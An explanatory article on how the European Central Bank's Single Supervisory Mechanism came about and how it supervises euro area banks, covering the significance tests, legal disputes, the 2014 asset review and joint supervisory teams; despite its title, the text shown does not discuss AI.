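# The Single Supervisory Mechanism: how the European Central Bank supervises euro area banks, and what an overseer of AI developers could take from it

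## Why euro area countries gave bank supervision to the European Central Bank

The Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM) is the system through which the European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities together supervise euro area banks. Before it started on 4 November 2014, each country supervised its own banks. The ECB now directly supervises the 111 largest, which hold over 85% of banking assets, according to the European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026). National supervisors still oversee around 2,000 smaller banks, but the ECB can take over supervision of any of them. The 21 countries that use the euro take part automatically, and other European Union (EU) members may apply to join, according to the ECB's *Frequently asked questions*.

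Governments rarely give up power over their banks. Euro area governments did so in large part because of what happened between 2008 and 2012, which is hard to understand without some background.

### What a bank supervisor does

A bank owes its depositors money that many of them can withdraw at any time, but it has lent much of that money out in loans that run for years. This works while the loans are sound and depositors believe that they are. The supervisor is the public authority that checks the soundness of each bank. It grants the licence and vets anyone who wants to buy a large stake. It then checks whether the bank has enough capital and enough assets that it can sell quickly, whether it has lent too much to one borrower, and whether its managers and internal controls are adequate. If it finds a weakness, it can demand extra capital from that bank and, as a last resort, withdraw the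 licence. The SSM Regulation, the founding law in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision* (2014), gives the ECB these tasks. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Prudential supervision of credit institutions* (2013), records that consumer protection and the fight against money laundering stayed with national authorities.

Supervisors mostly apply rules that others write. An international committee of supervisors and central bankers in Basel agrees minimum standards, and EU legislators turn them into law for every bank in the Union. Supervisors then judge how the rules apply in particular cases. For example, a rule can require a bank to recognise losses on loans that borrowers are unlikely to repay, but someone still has to examine a shipping company's accounts and decide whether it is likely to repay its loan.

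Monetary policy is a different job from bank supervision. A central bank sets interest rates for the whole economy to keep prices stable, not to benefit any one bank. The ECB now does both jobs and is legally required to keep them separate.

### The capital ratio

Much of supervision concerns the ratio of a bank's capital to its assets. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets, funded by €80 billion of deposits, €14 billion of bonds sold to investors, and €6 billion from its owners. The owners' €6 billion is the bank's capital. It is part of the bank's funding, not cash in a vault, and losses fall on it first because nobody can demand it back.

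Since some assets are riskier than others, the rules multiply each by a risk weight. The weights here are simplified.

| Asset | Amount (€ billion) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Business loans | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

The capital ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, here 6 / 60, or 10%. Supervisors look most closely at the ratio for Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1). CET1 is the kind of capital that best absorbs losses, and consists essentially of shareholders' money and retained profit.

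Now suppose the bank has to write off €3 billion of business loans. Its capital halves to €3 billion, its risk-weighted assets fall to €57 billion, and the ratio drops to 5.3%. To get back to 10%, the bank can raise €2.7 billion of new capital. If nobody will invest, it has to shrink its risk-weighted assets to €30 billion, which could mean cutting €27 billion from its remaining €37 billion of business loans. A supervisor who enforces the ratio in a recession will therefore be unpopular with local firms and their politicians.

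EU rules generally give a member state's debt in its own currency a weight of zero, so the bank needs no capital against its government bonds under this ratio. But if those bonds lose 15% of their value and the bank has to sell them, it also loses €3 billion, and its ratio falls to 5%.

### Banks across borders, supervisors within them

By 2008, banking groups from one EU country held large shares of the market in others, but national supervisors' powers stopped at the border. To supervise cross-border banks, the authorities relied on cooperation, increasingly through supervisory colleges, where supervisors from the home and host countries share information and try to agree. Each supervisor keeps its own powers, and the college cannot compel a member that disagrees.

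Fortis was a Belgian-Dutch group with large subsidiaries in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and the Belgian supervisor coordinated the other national supervisors. In 2007 it bought parts of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, which it then struggled to finance. In the last week of September 2008 its share price collapsed, institutional clients withdrew deposits, and other banks stopped making it overnight loans. The Dutch government bought the Dutch parts of the group. The Belgian government raised its stake in the Belgian bank to 99% and agreed to sell 75% of the bank to the French bank BNP Paribas. A Brussels court suspended that sale, which closed only in May 2009, after the parties had renegotiated it.

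A working group of the Basel committee studied the case in a March 2010 report published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). It found that the Dutch and Belgian supervisors had a long-standing relationship and shared information, but still assessed the situation differently and felt different degrees of urgency. This suggests that a better flow of information would not have been enough, because neither supervisor had authority over the whole bank.

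Dexia, a Belgian-French bank with a large presence in Luxembourg, ran into trouble in the same weeks as Fortis, but the three governments kept it in one piece, so national supervision did not have to end in a break-up. They jointly guaranteed its borrowing, with Belgium covering 60.5%, France 36.5% and Luxembourg 3%. They could base this split on the shares in Dexia that public bodies and institutional investors in the three countries already owned. Governments had no such basis for dividing the cost of Fortis. The working group concluded that national interests were most likely to drive decisions where countries had not agreed beforehand how to share losses, because each authority answers to its own taxpayers and depositors.

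The same accountability gives a national supervisor reasons to go easy on a bank before any crisis. Forcing a large domestic bank to admit its bad loans brings forward a loss that the supervisor's own government may have to cover, and it reduces lending at home. If the supervisor waits, the loans may recover, and if they don't, foreign creditors bear some of the loss. Economists have since modeled this incentive. The Fortis and Dexia cases are only indirect evidence for it, because they concern what authorities did once a bank was already failing. EU legislators evidently still took the concern seriously, because the SSM Regulation calls for supervision "unfettered by other, non-prudential considerations" and states that "mere coordination is not enough".

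### The loop between banks and governments

A bank can also be too big for its home state to support. Kaupthing, an Icelandic bank with assets of €58.3 billion, operated in 13 other jurisdictions. On 8 October 2008, the Icelandic supervisor told its German counterpart that Kaupthing would provide enough money to cover all deposits at its German branch. The next day, the Icelandic supervisor took control of the bank and the German supervisor froze the branch.

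The problem was worse in the euro area than in Iceland, which had its own currency, because euro area governments keep separate budgets but share one monetary policy. Ireland's government guaranteed its banks, and public debt rose sharply. High public debt can then start a cycle. Investors doubt the government's ability to repay and sell its bonds. Banks that hold those bonds lose capital, as in the example above. The government's implicit promise to support its banks is also worth less, so they pay more to borrow. They lend less, the economy shrinks, and tax revenue falls, which makes investors doubt the government even more.

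In 2014, when the SSM began, euro area banks held government bonds worth nearly 9% of their assets and 190% of their CET1 capital, according to *The bank-sovereign nexus* (Buch, 2026). A 10% fall in the price of all those bonds would have wiped out 19% of that capital if the banks had been forced to sell. The banks' own home governments had issued 39% of the bonds. By the end of 2025 that share had fallen to about 28%, and bond holdings now equal 170% of CET1 capital. Buch, who chairs the Supervisory Board, the ECB body that prepares supervisory decisions, concludes that the link between banks and governments is not currently a cause for concern to supervisors. The holdings have not shrunk relative to total assets (9.3%), but the banks have more capital to absorb a loss and have spread their bonds more widely.

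In June 2012 the vicious circle between banks and governments was worsening fast in Spain and Italy. Both governments were paying around 6–7% to borrow, according to *Post Summit Analysis* (2012) from the EPC, a Brussels think tank, and Spain had asked for up to €100 billion from the EU rescue funds to prop up its banks. But this help added to Spain's public debt, because the rescue fund could lend only to the government, which passed the money on to the banks. *Why is a direct bank recapitalisation instrument necessary?* from the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's permanent rescue fund, explains how this worked.

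### The bargain of June 2012

The obvious fix was for the rescue fund to buy shares in failing banks directly, without adding to the government's debt. But that would have put German, Dutch and Finnish money at risk in banks that other countries had supervised, possibly badly, so the countries providing the money had reason to want independent supervision first.

Euro area leaders met on 28 and 29 June 2012 and linked shared funding for banks to common supervision. The Council of the EU's *Euro Area Summit Statement* (2012) opens with the need "to break the vicious circle between banks and sovereigns". Under its terms, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) "could" recapitalise banks directly once an effective single supervisor, involving the ECB, was in place. Bruegel's *Yet another “break-or-make” summit* (2012), a think-tank commentary from the same day as the statement, treated common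 supervision as the necessary first step towards common insurance.

The prospect of direct rescues from the fund faded almost at once. *‘Just in case’*, the ESM's own history, recounts that the finance ministers of Germany, the Netherlands and Finland met in Helsinki that September and declared such rescues a last resort. Shareholders, creditors and the bank's home government would have to pay first, and the ministers did not think the fund was meant to make up for failures of national supervision. Ministers later capped the instrument for direct rescues at €60 billion. It became available in December 2014, a month after the SSM started, and has not been used.

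Two rehearsals in 2014 suggest that it might have disappointed anyway. In both, ESM staff used disguised data from real countries to work through a request to rescue one invented bank, and concluded that the country would need a full loan programme as well. The fund would have taken perhaps 70–80% of the bank's shares, so a government would probably have preferred to borrow and keep control of its bank.

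So the countries in trouble gave up supervision for the prospect of money they never received. The prospect still had some value. The fund's former head of banking recalls that it helped calm fears that Europe could not manage the crisis, though an insider's account like this is hard to test.

The Council, in which the member governments sit, carried out the supervisory half of the bargain by adopting the SSM Regulation on 15 October 2013. The Council said it chose the ECB for its expertise in financial stability, and many national central banks already supervised banks. The ECB had about a year to hire staff, write procedures and review the balance sheets of the largest banks. On 4 November 2014 it took over supervision of 120 banking groups, essentially those with more than €30 billion in assets or special national importance.

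### Who does what

Several bodies with similar names share the work.

- The ECB supervises the significant banks. Its Supervisory Board, with members from the ECB and from each national supervisor, drafts the decisions. Its Governing Council, which also sets interest rates, formally adopts them: a draft takes effect unless the Council objects in time.
- National supervisors, such as BaFin in Germany, supervise the less significant banks and supply staff to the teams that supervise the significant ones. EU law calls them national competent authorities.
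- The European Banking Authority (EBA), which dates from 2011, covers the whole EU. It drafts detailed rules and pushes supervisors to apply them alike, but it does not run the day-to-day supervision of banks.
- The Single Resolution Board (SRB) takes over when a significant bank is failing, and decides how to sell it or wind it down. It can draw on a fund of more than €81 billion that the banks themselves have paid for.

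### What exists in 2026, and what is missing

The SSM was meant to be the first part of a banking union that would also include common rules, common handling of failing banks and a new framework for deposit insurance. Common supervision exists, as does common resolution (dealing with failing banks outside ordinary bankruptcy). In April 2026 the EU published a reform of its crisis rules that, according to the SRB, gives authorities more options for small and mid-sized banks. Most of the reform's central regulation applies only from May 2028 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

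The resolution fund still has no lender to back it if a crisis uses up its money. Euro area countries agreed to give the ESM that role and, in exchange, to retire its unused instrument for rescuing banks directly. Nineteen members have ratified the treaty change, but Italy's parliament voted it down in December 2023, and ESM (2026) still lists the new role as awaiting ratification.

The larger gap is deposit insurance, which is still national. If a bank fails, a national scheme repays each depositor up to €100,000. Across the EU, these schemes held €85 billion at the end of 2025 against €9.1 trillion of covered deposits, according to the EBA's *EU deposit guarantee scheme funds to protect depositors against bank failures* (2026). That is about 93 cents for every €100. It is plenty for a small failure, but in a big one people would look to their own government for the money, and the loop could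 start again.

National deposit insurance also makes the common supervisor less effective. If a foreign bank fails to support its subsidiary, the host country's insurance scheme may have to pay, so the host country wants capital and liquid assets kept locally. The European Commission cites an ECB estimate that banks could free about €230 billion of liquid assets if such constraints were removed. The law already lets the ECB waive some local liquidity requirements, but Buch observes that banks seldom use the option.

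The Commission proposed a common deposit insurance scheme on 24 November 2015, and it has been blocked ever since, according to BTA's *Banking Union Still Awaits Final Pillar as EU Pushes Deeper Integration*. German resistance is a large part of the reason. German savings banks and cooperative banks run their own protection schemes, and in July 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz told a conference of the sector that there was "absolutely no reason to communitise systems that work" nationally, as Agence Europe's *Friedrich Merz rejects creation of European bank deposit insurance scheme* reported. Supporters say a depositor's euro should be equally safe in every country. The EBA repeated its support for the scheme in November 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *EBA backs European deposit insurance push as banking union advances* (2026).

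The Commission's director-general for financial services, Berrigan (2026), has confirmed that it now intends to drop the 2015 text and make new proposals, due in the first quarter of 2027. Its outline aims to protect depositors equally throughout the banking union and would work within the existing central and national safety nets. It does not promise a single common fund.

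## Which banks moved to the ECB and on what legal basis

The SSM covers every bank in the participating countries, but the ECB directly supervises only those that the law calls significant. Whether a bank is significant depends mostly on its size, either in absolute terms or relative to its home country's economy, and not at all on how risky it is.

### The tests of significance

Article 6 of the SSM Regulation contains the tests, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2019) quotes at length. Any one of these is normally enough to make a bank significant:

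- Its assets exceed €30 billion.
- Its assets exceed 20% of its home country's annual output (GDP), unless they are below €5 billion.
- Its national supervisor considers it important to the domestic economy, and the ECB agrees after examining the bank and its balance sheet.
- It has banking subsidiaries in more than one participating country, a significant part of its assets or liabilities lies across borders, and the ECB chooses to treat it as significant.
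- It has requested or received rescue money directly from the ESM or the temporary fund that preceded it.
- It is one of the three most significant banks in its country.

The ECB applies the tests to a banking group as a whole, so a group cannot stay under €30 billion by dividing its business among subsidiaries. Three invented banks show how the tests interact.

| Bank | Assets (€ billion) | Home GDP (€ billion) | Assets as share of GDP | Rank at home | Supervisor |
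|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 29 | 4,000 | 0.7% | 25th | National |
| Belmar | 8 | 30 | 27% | 4th | ECB |
| Corvo | 4 | 16 | 25% | 3rd | ECB |

Arden is more than twice as large as Belmar and Corvo combined, yet it stays with its national supervisor while they move to the ECB. Arden's country could absorb the cost of its failure, but Belmar's failure could ruin its government financially. Corvo falls below the €5 billion floor for the 20% test, but the ECB supervises it because it is one of its country's three largest banks.

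If Arden now buys €2 billion of mortgages, it crosses the €30 billion threshold and moves to ECB supervision, although it is hardly more dangerous than before. The ECB could also have chosen to supervise Arden at €29 billion if the bank had done much of its business through subsidiaries in other euro area countries.

Most significant banks are above the €30 billion asset threshold. In the third quarter of 2025, only 16 of the 111 had assets below it, according to statistics from the ECB (2025).

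The number of significant groups changes often. The ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025) lists 112 for 1 January 2026, made up of 820 entities, along with 2,139 less significant banks. The number of significant groups on the ECB's *List of supervised banks* has since fallen to 110.

The ECB reviews every bank's status once a year, and again when a merger or a new licence changes the facts. In 2025, Monte dei Paschi di Siena bought control of Mediobanca, another large Italian bank, so the two groups became one. A purchase can also bring a new group under ECB supervision. The holding company CREDITAS B.V. became significant on 11 June 2026 because it had bought control of a Maltese group that the ECB already supervised (ECB, 2026).

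### Who does what for which bank

Most tasks follow the division between significant and less significant banks, but some don't.

| Task | Significant bank | Less significant bank |
|---|---|---|
| Granting and withdrawing the banking licence | ECB | ECB |
| Approving the purchase of a large stake | ECB | ECB |
| Checking capital, liquidity and large loans | ECB | National supervisor |
| Policing money-laundering rules | National authority | National authority |
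| Licensing business that exists only in national law | National authority | National authority |

Even the smallest cooperative bank needs the ECB's approval to get a licence, although it may never deal with the ECB again. The national supervisor drafts the licensing decision, and the ECB makes the final one. A large bank such as Deutsche Bank would still need a German authorisation to issue Pfandbriefe, a type of German covered bond, because no EU law governs that permission. BaFin (2019) gives this example and also lists duties on securities prospectuses, which BaFin still enforces at significant banks.

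The ECB can influence how national supervisors treat the smaller banks. The supervisors report to it regularly, and it can issue guidelines and general instructions, request information, and use its own investigatory powers. But it cannot tell a national supervisor how to handle one particular small bank (Schammo 2021, *Institutional Change in the Banking Union*). To overrule a national supervisor on such a bank, it has to take over the bank's supervision itself.

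The ECB may take over direct supervision of a bank at any time, after consulting the national supervisor or at that supervisor's request, when this is necessary to apply high standards consistently. Recent uses of this power appear routine rather than a penalty for lax supervision. The ECB had used it to supervise RBS Holdings in the Netherlands and the Lithuanian holding company of Revolut, an online bank. By the 2025 review, both had grown past the ordinary thresholds, so the ECB no longer needed the power to keep supervising them. The Lithuanian bank Artea no longer qualified as one of the country's three largest, so the ECB invoked the power to keep supervising it. The ECB's notice lists only the legal grounds, but a wish to avoid passing banks back and forth between supervisors would explain all three cases.

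### A treaty clause from 1992

A new treaty would have needed ratification in every member state, which can take years and can fail. The governments instead used a clause that had been in the EU treaties since Maastricht in 1992. The clause, now Article 127(6), lets the Council give the ECB "specific tasks" concerning policies on the prudential supervision of banks, meaning supervision of their soundness. The Council must act unanimously. It must also consult the European Parliament and the ECB, but it doesn't need their consent (Anzini, 2019, *What Role is left for National Authorities within the Single Supervisory Mechanism?*).

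The unanimity requirement gave every government a veto, including those that had no intention of joining, of which Britain was the most important. In 2013 the EBA acquired extra voting requirements to accommodate countries outside the banking union. Any later amendment of the SSM Regulation also requires unanimity, so the system is hard to change even though it was set up quickly.

The Commission had proposed that the ECB supervise all banks, and France wanted this too. Germany led a group of governments that resisted, in line with lobbying from its regional and savings banks. Germany had a lot at stake. In 2018 the ECB supervised about 80% of bank assets in the euro area but only 60% in Germany, where some 1,400 lenders remained with BaFin, according to figures from BaFin's president in Matussek (2019), *German Judges Reopen Old Wounds Over Scope of ECB Powers*. The compromise was to divide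 banks into significant and less significant ones.

It also left open whether "specific tasks" limits how much supervision the ECB may receive or merely requires the law to spell out what the ECB receives. The SSM Regulation gives the ECB a numbered list of tasks, evidently with this phrase in mind, but the list covers most of what any bank supervisor does.

### One supervisor, many national laws

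An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive requires each state to pass its own law to reach a common result. Much of EU banking law consists of directives, and regulations also sometimes let states choose between options.

The ECB therefore has to apply national laws as well as EU law. If Austria and Portugal have implemented the same directive in different words, the ECB applies the Austrian text to Austrian banks and the Portuguese text to Portuguese ones. It must also respect the choices states have made where a regulation gives them options. Schammo quotes a description of this arrangement as "rather unprecedented in the law of the Union". If the ECB needs a power that exists only in national law, and the SSM Regulation doesn't give it that power directly, it can instruct the national supervisor to use it.

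A dispute with the Austrian bank BAWAG shows how this can complicate a case. In 2016 BAWAG bought into a €1.4 billion portfolio of French property loans through a fund. The ECB later imposed a measure on it for exceeding the limits on large exposures, which cap how much a bank may have at stake with one borrower or connected group. BAWAG challenged the measure in court. *EU court's judgment sheds new light* (2024), a note on the ruling by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the issues as the ECB's power to apply national law and the meaning of national provisions that implement EU directives. The EU court therefore had to consider an Austrian statute to review the ECB's decision.

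Having a single supervisor also makes such differences more visible. Before 2014 each supervisor worked with one national law and had little reason to notice the others. The ECB now has to explain to similar banks why it treats them differently, and sometimes the only reason is that their national parliaments passed different laws.

### Joining from outside the euro

ECB decisions have no direct legal force in EU countries that keep their own currency. Article 7 of the SSM Regulation lets these countries join the SSM through an arrangement called close cooperation. A joining country passes a law that obliges its supervisor to follow the ECB's instructions, and the ECB then supervises the country's significant banks through that supervisor.

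A participating country outside the euro area has a vote on the Supervisory Board but not on the Governing Council, because the treaty reserves Governing Council seats for the ECB's executives and the heads of the euro area's central banks. To compensate, the country can object to a draft decision. It can also leave the arrangement, which euro area countries cannot do.

Bulgaria and Croatia both entered close cooperation in October 2020. Croatia adopted the euro in 2023. Bulgaria remained in close cooperation until 1 January 2026, when it became the 21st member of the euro area (ECB, 2026). Since then the ECB has been able to address decisions to Bulgarian banks directly, and the governor of Bulgaria's central bank has sat on the Governing Council. Both countries used close cooperation as a step towards the euro, so it is hard to tell how attractive it would be to a government that wanted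 only common supervision.

### Whose power is it?

Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, or L-Bank, is a development bank wholly owned by a German state. It had assets of €70 billion, according to the law firm White & Case, far above the €30 billion threshold. But L-Bank sought an exception, which the SSM Regulation allows in "particular circumstances". It argued that it was low-risk and could hardly become insolvent, and that German supervision would be enough to protect financial stability.

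The EU's General Court rejected this in May 2017. According to the court's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by the Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2017), the exception applies only if national authorities would do better than the ECB, and L-Bank had argued only that they would do well enough. L-Bank argued on appeal that nobody could ever meet such a standard. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, disagreed and upheld the ruling on 8 May 2019.

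The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, thought L-Bank's low risk was irrelevant because legislators had lost confidence in anyone's ability to tell in advance which banks could endanger the system. They had therefore treated every bank above a certain size as a possible danger. Anzini summarises this opinion and also reports that a directive of 20 May 2019, twelve days after the judgment against L-Bank, put the bank on a list of exempt institutions, which released it from the ECB supervision it had challenged in court.

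The case matters mainly because the General Court stated in passing that the ECB has exclusive power over less significant banks for tasks under the SSM Regulation. National supervisors carry out those tasks in a decentralised way, exercising the ECB's power rather than their own. The Court of Justice agreed.

The regulation can be read in more than one way. Article 4 makes the ECB "exclusively competent" for the listed tasks in relation to "all" banks, but "within the framework of Article 6", which leaves most of the work on smaller banks to national supervisors. This could mean that the ECB has authority over smaller banks and lets national supervisors do the work, or that national supervisors kept their own authority over them. The EU courts chose the first reading. They relied on the word "all", and the General Court also pointed to the ECB's right to instruct national supervisors and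 to take over the supervision of banks from them.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court chose the federation. On 30 July 2019 it rejected a complaint that the banking union violated the German constitution, but its reasons contradict those of the EU courts. Schammo, who worked from the German text, sets out the argument:

1. Article 127(6) permits the transfer of specific tasks, so a complete transfer of bank supervision would breach the treaty.
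2. The SSM Regulation ranks below the treaty, so judges have to read it in a way that fits the treaty.
3. National supervisors therefore act on their own original authority when they supervise less significant banks.
4. The ECB's right to take over a bank is a last resort. Until the ECB uses it, most of the supervision of that bank is outside its competence.

The court also warned that if the regulation had transferred all bank supervision to the ECB, it would have exceeded the powers that the member states have given the EU (*ultra vires*).

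The German judges said this less than three months after the Court of Justice had ruled the opposite. They held that the L-Bank case concerned only the meaning of "particular circumstances" and that the EU courts' wider statements had little bearing on their own case. BaFin described this diplomatically, writing that the judges "avoided clashing with their EU counterparts". Schammo (2020), in *Matching or clashing?*, calls some of the German judges' reasoning "legal gymnastics", but he also finds the General Court "at times sloppy".

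Both criticisms seem fair. The General Court gave no weight to the words "within the framework of Article 6" when it determined the scope of the ECB's power. The German court relied on a statement in the regulation's preamble that supervision "remains mostly at national level". Schammo shows that this statement appears to come from the Commission's original proposal, which would have centralised everything, so it must describe the situation the law was about to change. The German court's view of takeovers as a last resort is also hard to reconcile with how the ECB has since kept Artea under its supervision.

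Anzini disagrees with the EU courts on different grounds. She argues that bank supervision is part of the EU's internal market, where the Union and its member states share powers. She supports this by noting that countries outside the euro can join the SSM. If she is right, the treaty doesn't allow the ECB's power to be exclusive in the sense the General Court meant.

The answer makes little difference to supervisors' daily work, because the ECB's written powers are the same either way. It may matter more later. If national supervisors act on their own authority, they answer to their parliaments, and the ECB has reason to seek their agreement. If they are carrying out an ECB power, the ECB can more easily treat them as subordinates, and it becomes easier to argue for a right to instruct them on individual banks. Schammo considers these effects plausible but notes the lack of robust evidence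 on how the ECB behaves towards national supervisors.

There is also a risk of open conflict between the German and EU courts. Under EU law the Court of Justice has the last word on what EU law means, but the German court has never fully accepted this. In May 2020, in a case about the ECB's bond purchases, it declared for the first time that both the ECB and the Court of Justice had exceeded their powers, which made its warning about bank supervision harder to dismiss. It ordered Germany's central bank to stop taking part in the purchases within three months unless the ECB remedied the failings.

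### What the ECB found before it took over

Before the ECB took responsibility for the banks, it needed to know how large their unreported losses were. The ECB and national supervisors therefore spent a year examining 130 banks with assets of €22 trillion, 82% of all bank assets in the euro area. The ECB (2014) published the results on 26 October 2014, nine days before the SSM started.

The examination began with an asset quality review, which checked whether the banks had valued their assets correctly at the end of 2013. More than 6,000 experts reviewed over 800 portfolios and the credit of 119,000 borrowers. They applied the same definition of a non-performing loan to every bank, counting any loan that was 90 days overdue, impaired or in default. By this definition, the banks had €879 billion of such exposures, €136 billion more than before the review. They also found that the banks had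 overvalued their assets by €48 billion.

A stress test then used information from the review to estimate how the banks' capital would change over the following years. Banks had to keep a CET1 ratio of at least 8% if the economy developed as expected and 5.5% in a severe downturn. The invented bank in the previous section, whose ratio fell to 5.3% after a €3 billion loss, would have missed the 5.5% minimum by about €0.14 billion. For the real banks, the downturn would have reduced capital by €263 billion and lowered the median ratio from 12.4% to 8.3%.

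Twenty-five banks had capital shortfalls, totalling €25 billion. Nine were Italian, three Greek and three Cypriot, while Germany and France had one each, according to Mondaq's *ECB comprehensive assessment results announced*. Twelve had already covered their shortfalls by raising capital during 2014. The rest had two weeks to submit a plan and up to nine months to raise the money.

These gaps understate the effect of the exercise, because banks had more than a year's notice. Between the announcement in July 2013 and the results, the 30 largest banks strengthened their balance sheets by more than €200 billion, including €60 billion of new capital. Some of them would have done this anyway, and the ECB had an interest in presenting the exercise as a success.

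The review is less clear evidence of how well the old national supervisors had done their job. The €48 billion correction was only about 0.2% of the banks' assets, though it was a much larger share of their capital. The €136 billion increase in bad loans is more striking, at 18%, but part of it may reflect different national definitions rather than lenient supervision. Although the banks all took the same test, EU rules still let countries define capital somewhat differently, so a ratio of 8% could represent stronger capital in one country than in another. The ECB made reducing these differences a priority once it was in charge.

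## Joint supervisory teams and the people in them

A joint supervisory team supervises each significant bank day to day. An ECB employee leads each team, but most team members have come from national supervisors. The ECB could hardly have started any other way, because it was short of staff and national supervisors already had people who knew the banks, spoke their language and understood the local law. On the day the ECB took over 120 banking groups, the departments that supply its share of the teams had 330 full-time staff, against a budget for 403, according to *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016), a report by the EU's external auditor, the European Court of Auditors.

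### Who appoints the members and who instructs them

The SSM Framework Regulation, which the ECB adopted in 2014 to fill in the details of the founding law, sets out the structure in Articles 3 to 6:

1. The ECB sets up one team for each significant bank or banking group and is in charge of its composition.
2. National supervisors choose which of their own employees join, and one person may serve on several teams. A central bank that helps to supervise banks under national law can also send staff, even if it is not the country's official supervisor.
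3. The ECB can require a national supervisor to change its appointments if this would improve the composition of the team.
4. The ECB employee who leads the team is its coordinator. Each national supervisor that sends more than one person names one of them as sub-coordinator.
5. Members follow the coordinator's instructions on their work for the team. A sub-coordinator may instruct colleagues from the same authority, provided the instructions don't conflict with the coordinator's.

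A hypothetical bank, Tauern, has its head office in Austria and subsidiaries in Slovakia and Croatia. One team supervises the whole group. Its members come from the ECB, Austria's financial market authority and central bank, and the central banks of Slovakia and Croatia. If the Slovak sub-coordinator wants two colleagues to study mortgages but the coordinator wants them to study loans to property developers, the coordinator decides. For a group like this, the coordinator and sub-coordinators also form a smaller core team that divides up the work, according to the ECB's supervisory manual (2024).

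A team covers only the part of a group that lies inside the SSM. When Bulgaria entered close cooperation, the ECB already supervised the Belgian, Greek and Italian parents of three Bulgarian banks, so Bulgarian supervisors joined the existing teams for those groups. DSK Bank got its own team because it belongs to a group based in Hungary, which does not take part in the SSM.

The ECB's authority over the teams' composition is limited, because Article 4 also requires the ECB and the national supervisors to "agree on the use of NCA resources", meaning the national supervisors' staff. The regulation doesn't specify how many people a national supervisor must provide.

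### Two lines of authority

A national member of a team keeps the same employer as before, so authority over that person is split.

| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Tasks within the team | ECB coordinator |
| Appointment to the team | National supervisor, but the ECB can require a change |
| Share of working time spent on the team | ECB and national supervisor, by agreement |
| Any other work | National line manager |
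| Appraisal and other personnel matters | National supervisor |

In 2016, 14 of the 21 national authorities capped work for the teams at 80% of a person's time, which left one day a week for national tasks. The ECB had just begun a trial in which coordinators gave formal feedback on sub-coordinators but not on other national staff. Of the national supervisors that answered the auditors' questionnaire, 80% said they received feedback from the ECB, but only 33% took it into account in their own appraisals. National law may prevent some of them from using it.

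A supervisor in Vienna may therefore gain little by impressing the coordinator and lose nothing by putting a Viennese manager's request first. The European Court of Auditors warned that national staff could end up putting their national work first, but did not report a case of it. The ECB objected to the auditors' phrase "conflicting reporting lines" and called the lines parallel, because national managers are responsible only for personnel matters and for work outside the SSM. This is correct on paper, but in practice staff have to fit the work for both lines into the same week, and only the national line leads to promotion.

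An internal ECB review from December 2015 found that cooperation within the teams was generally good. In the largest teams, the sub-coordinators essentially handed out the tasks, and the coordinator sometimes knew little about how efficiently they did so. Sometimes the ECB and national members of a team took the same question to specialists at their own institutions, which duplicated work and delayed decisions. Banks wrote to their team through a shared mailbox that national members could not open until September 2016.

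The ECB's right to ask for a different person also had little effect. All 12 national supervisors that replied to the auditors said the ECB had never rejected one of their candidates. The ECB had no procedure for judging candidates, and national supervisors cited data protection as a reason not to share details of their qualifications. The ECB explained that neither side had enough spare staff to pick the ideal person for each team. This shortage is probably the main reason the right had little effect, since refusing a candidate achieves little when there is nobody else to send.

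In most teams for the largest banks, at least 70% of the members came from the bank's home country, and in many teams for smaller banks the share was higher. Governments moved supervision to the ECB partly because national supervisors had reasons to go easy on their own banks, yet many of the same people still supervise those banks. They now work under a foreign coordinator and no longer make the final decisions, which may be enough to change the outcome, but staffing figures don't show whether it is.

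### Foreign coordinators on fixed terms

The ECB's guide to banking supervision recommends that a coordinator generally not come from the bank's home country. The auditors found that 18 of 123 coordinators came from the same country as their bank. These coordinators led teams for Belgian, German, Spanish and Italian banks, mostly smaller ones. The ECB replied that the guide was not legally binding, but it planned to move them to other teams in three waves by about June 2017.

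The ECB appoints coordinators for three to five years and expects other team members to rotate too, though not all at once. In 2016 this was only an intention, and the ECB did not expect to formalise it before the end of 2017.

Both rules should make it harder for a coordinator to grow too close to a bank. A Finnish coordinator is less likely to have old colleagues at Tauern or to want a future job in Vienna, and will have moved on before the relationship becomes too comfortable. But the rules also mean that the coordinator knows less about the bank. The Finn may not read German well and will need years to understand the bank, while the Austrian members may have followed it for a decade. This gives the national members influence beyond their place in the chain of command.

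Language causes friction with the banks as well. The teams work in English, and the auditors heard complaints that banks had to supply English versions of documents even when some team members spoke the bank's language.

### A year with one team

The team plans each year's supervision of Tauern by combining the ECB's priorities for all banks, such as resilience to geopolitical shocks, with its own concerns about the bank. The resulting supervisory examination programme lists the main tasks for the next 12 months, their dates and objectives, and any inspections the team would like. By the end of the preceding year, the ECB sends the bank a simplified version so that it knows which activities will need its help. The ECB also now expects teams to define in advance what each activity should change at the bank and how they could measure the change.

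Teams assess a stable bank with a simple business less often or in less depth, and spend the time this saves on banks that are riskier or more important to the financial system.

Throughout the year, Tauern sends standard reports on its capital, liquidity and large loans to its national supervisor, which checks them and passes them on to the ECB. The ECB's computers run further checks, and the figures usually reach the team the next day. The ECB tests, for instance, whether a number differs sharply from the bank's earlier figures or from those of similar banks. If Tauern's bad loans appeared to halve in one quarter, the ECB would ask about the change through the national supervisor. The bank might have sold a portfolio, or somebody might have filled in the wrong column. Each team also receives a quarterly report on the quality of its bank's data, and can raise persistent problems with the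 bank's managers.

The ECB also collects figures beyond the standard reports for the yearly assessment, and it tailors this collection to the complexity of the bank. Banks have long complained about the amount of reporting, and the ECB has cut the number of data points in this collection by 18.5% for 2026.

Between reports, the team answers the bank's questions and meets with it at the ECB, the national supervisors' offices or the bank itself. The European Court of Auditors surveyed significant banks about these contacts, and 69 of 129 replied. About 80% said their team answered within a reasonable time, but 26% could recall questions that went unanswered or got answers they could not understand. Banks have an interest in how their supervisor looks, so the survey is better evidence about practical matters like response times than about whether the teams asked the right questions.

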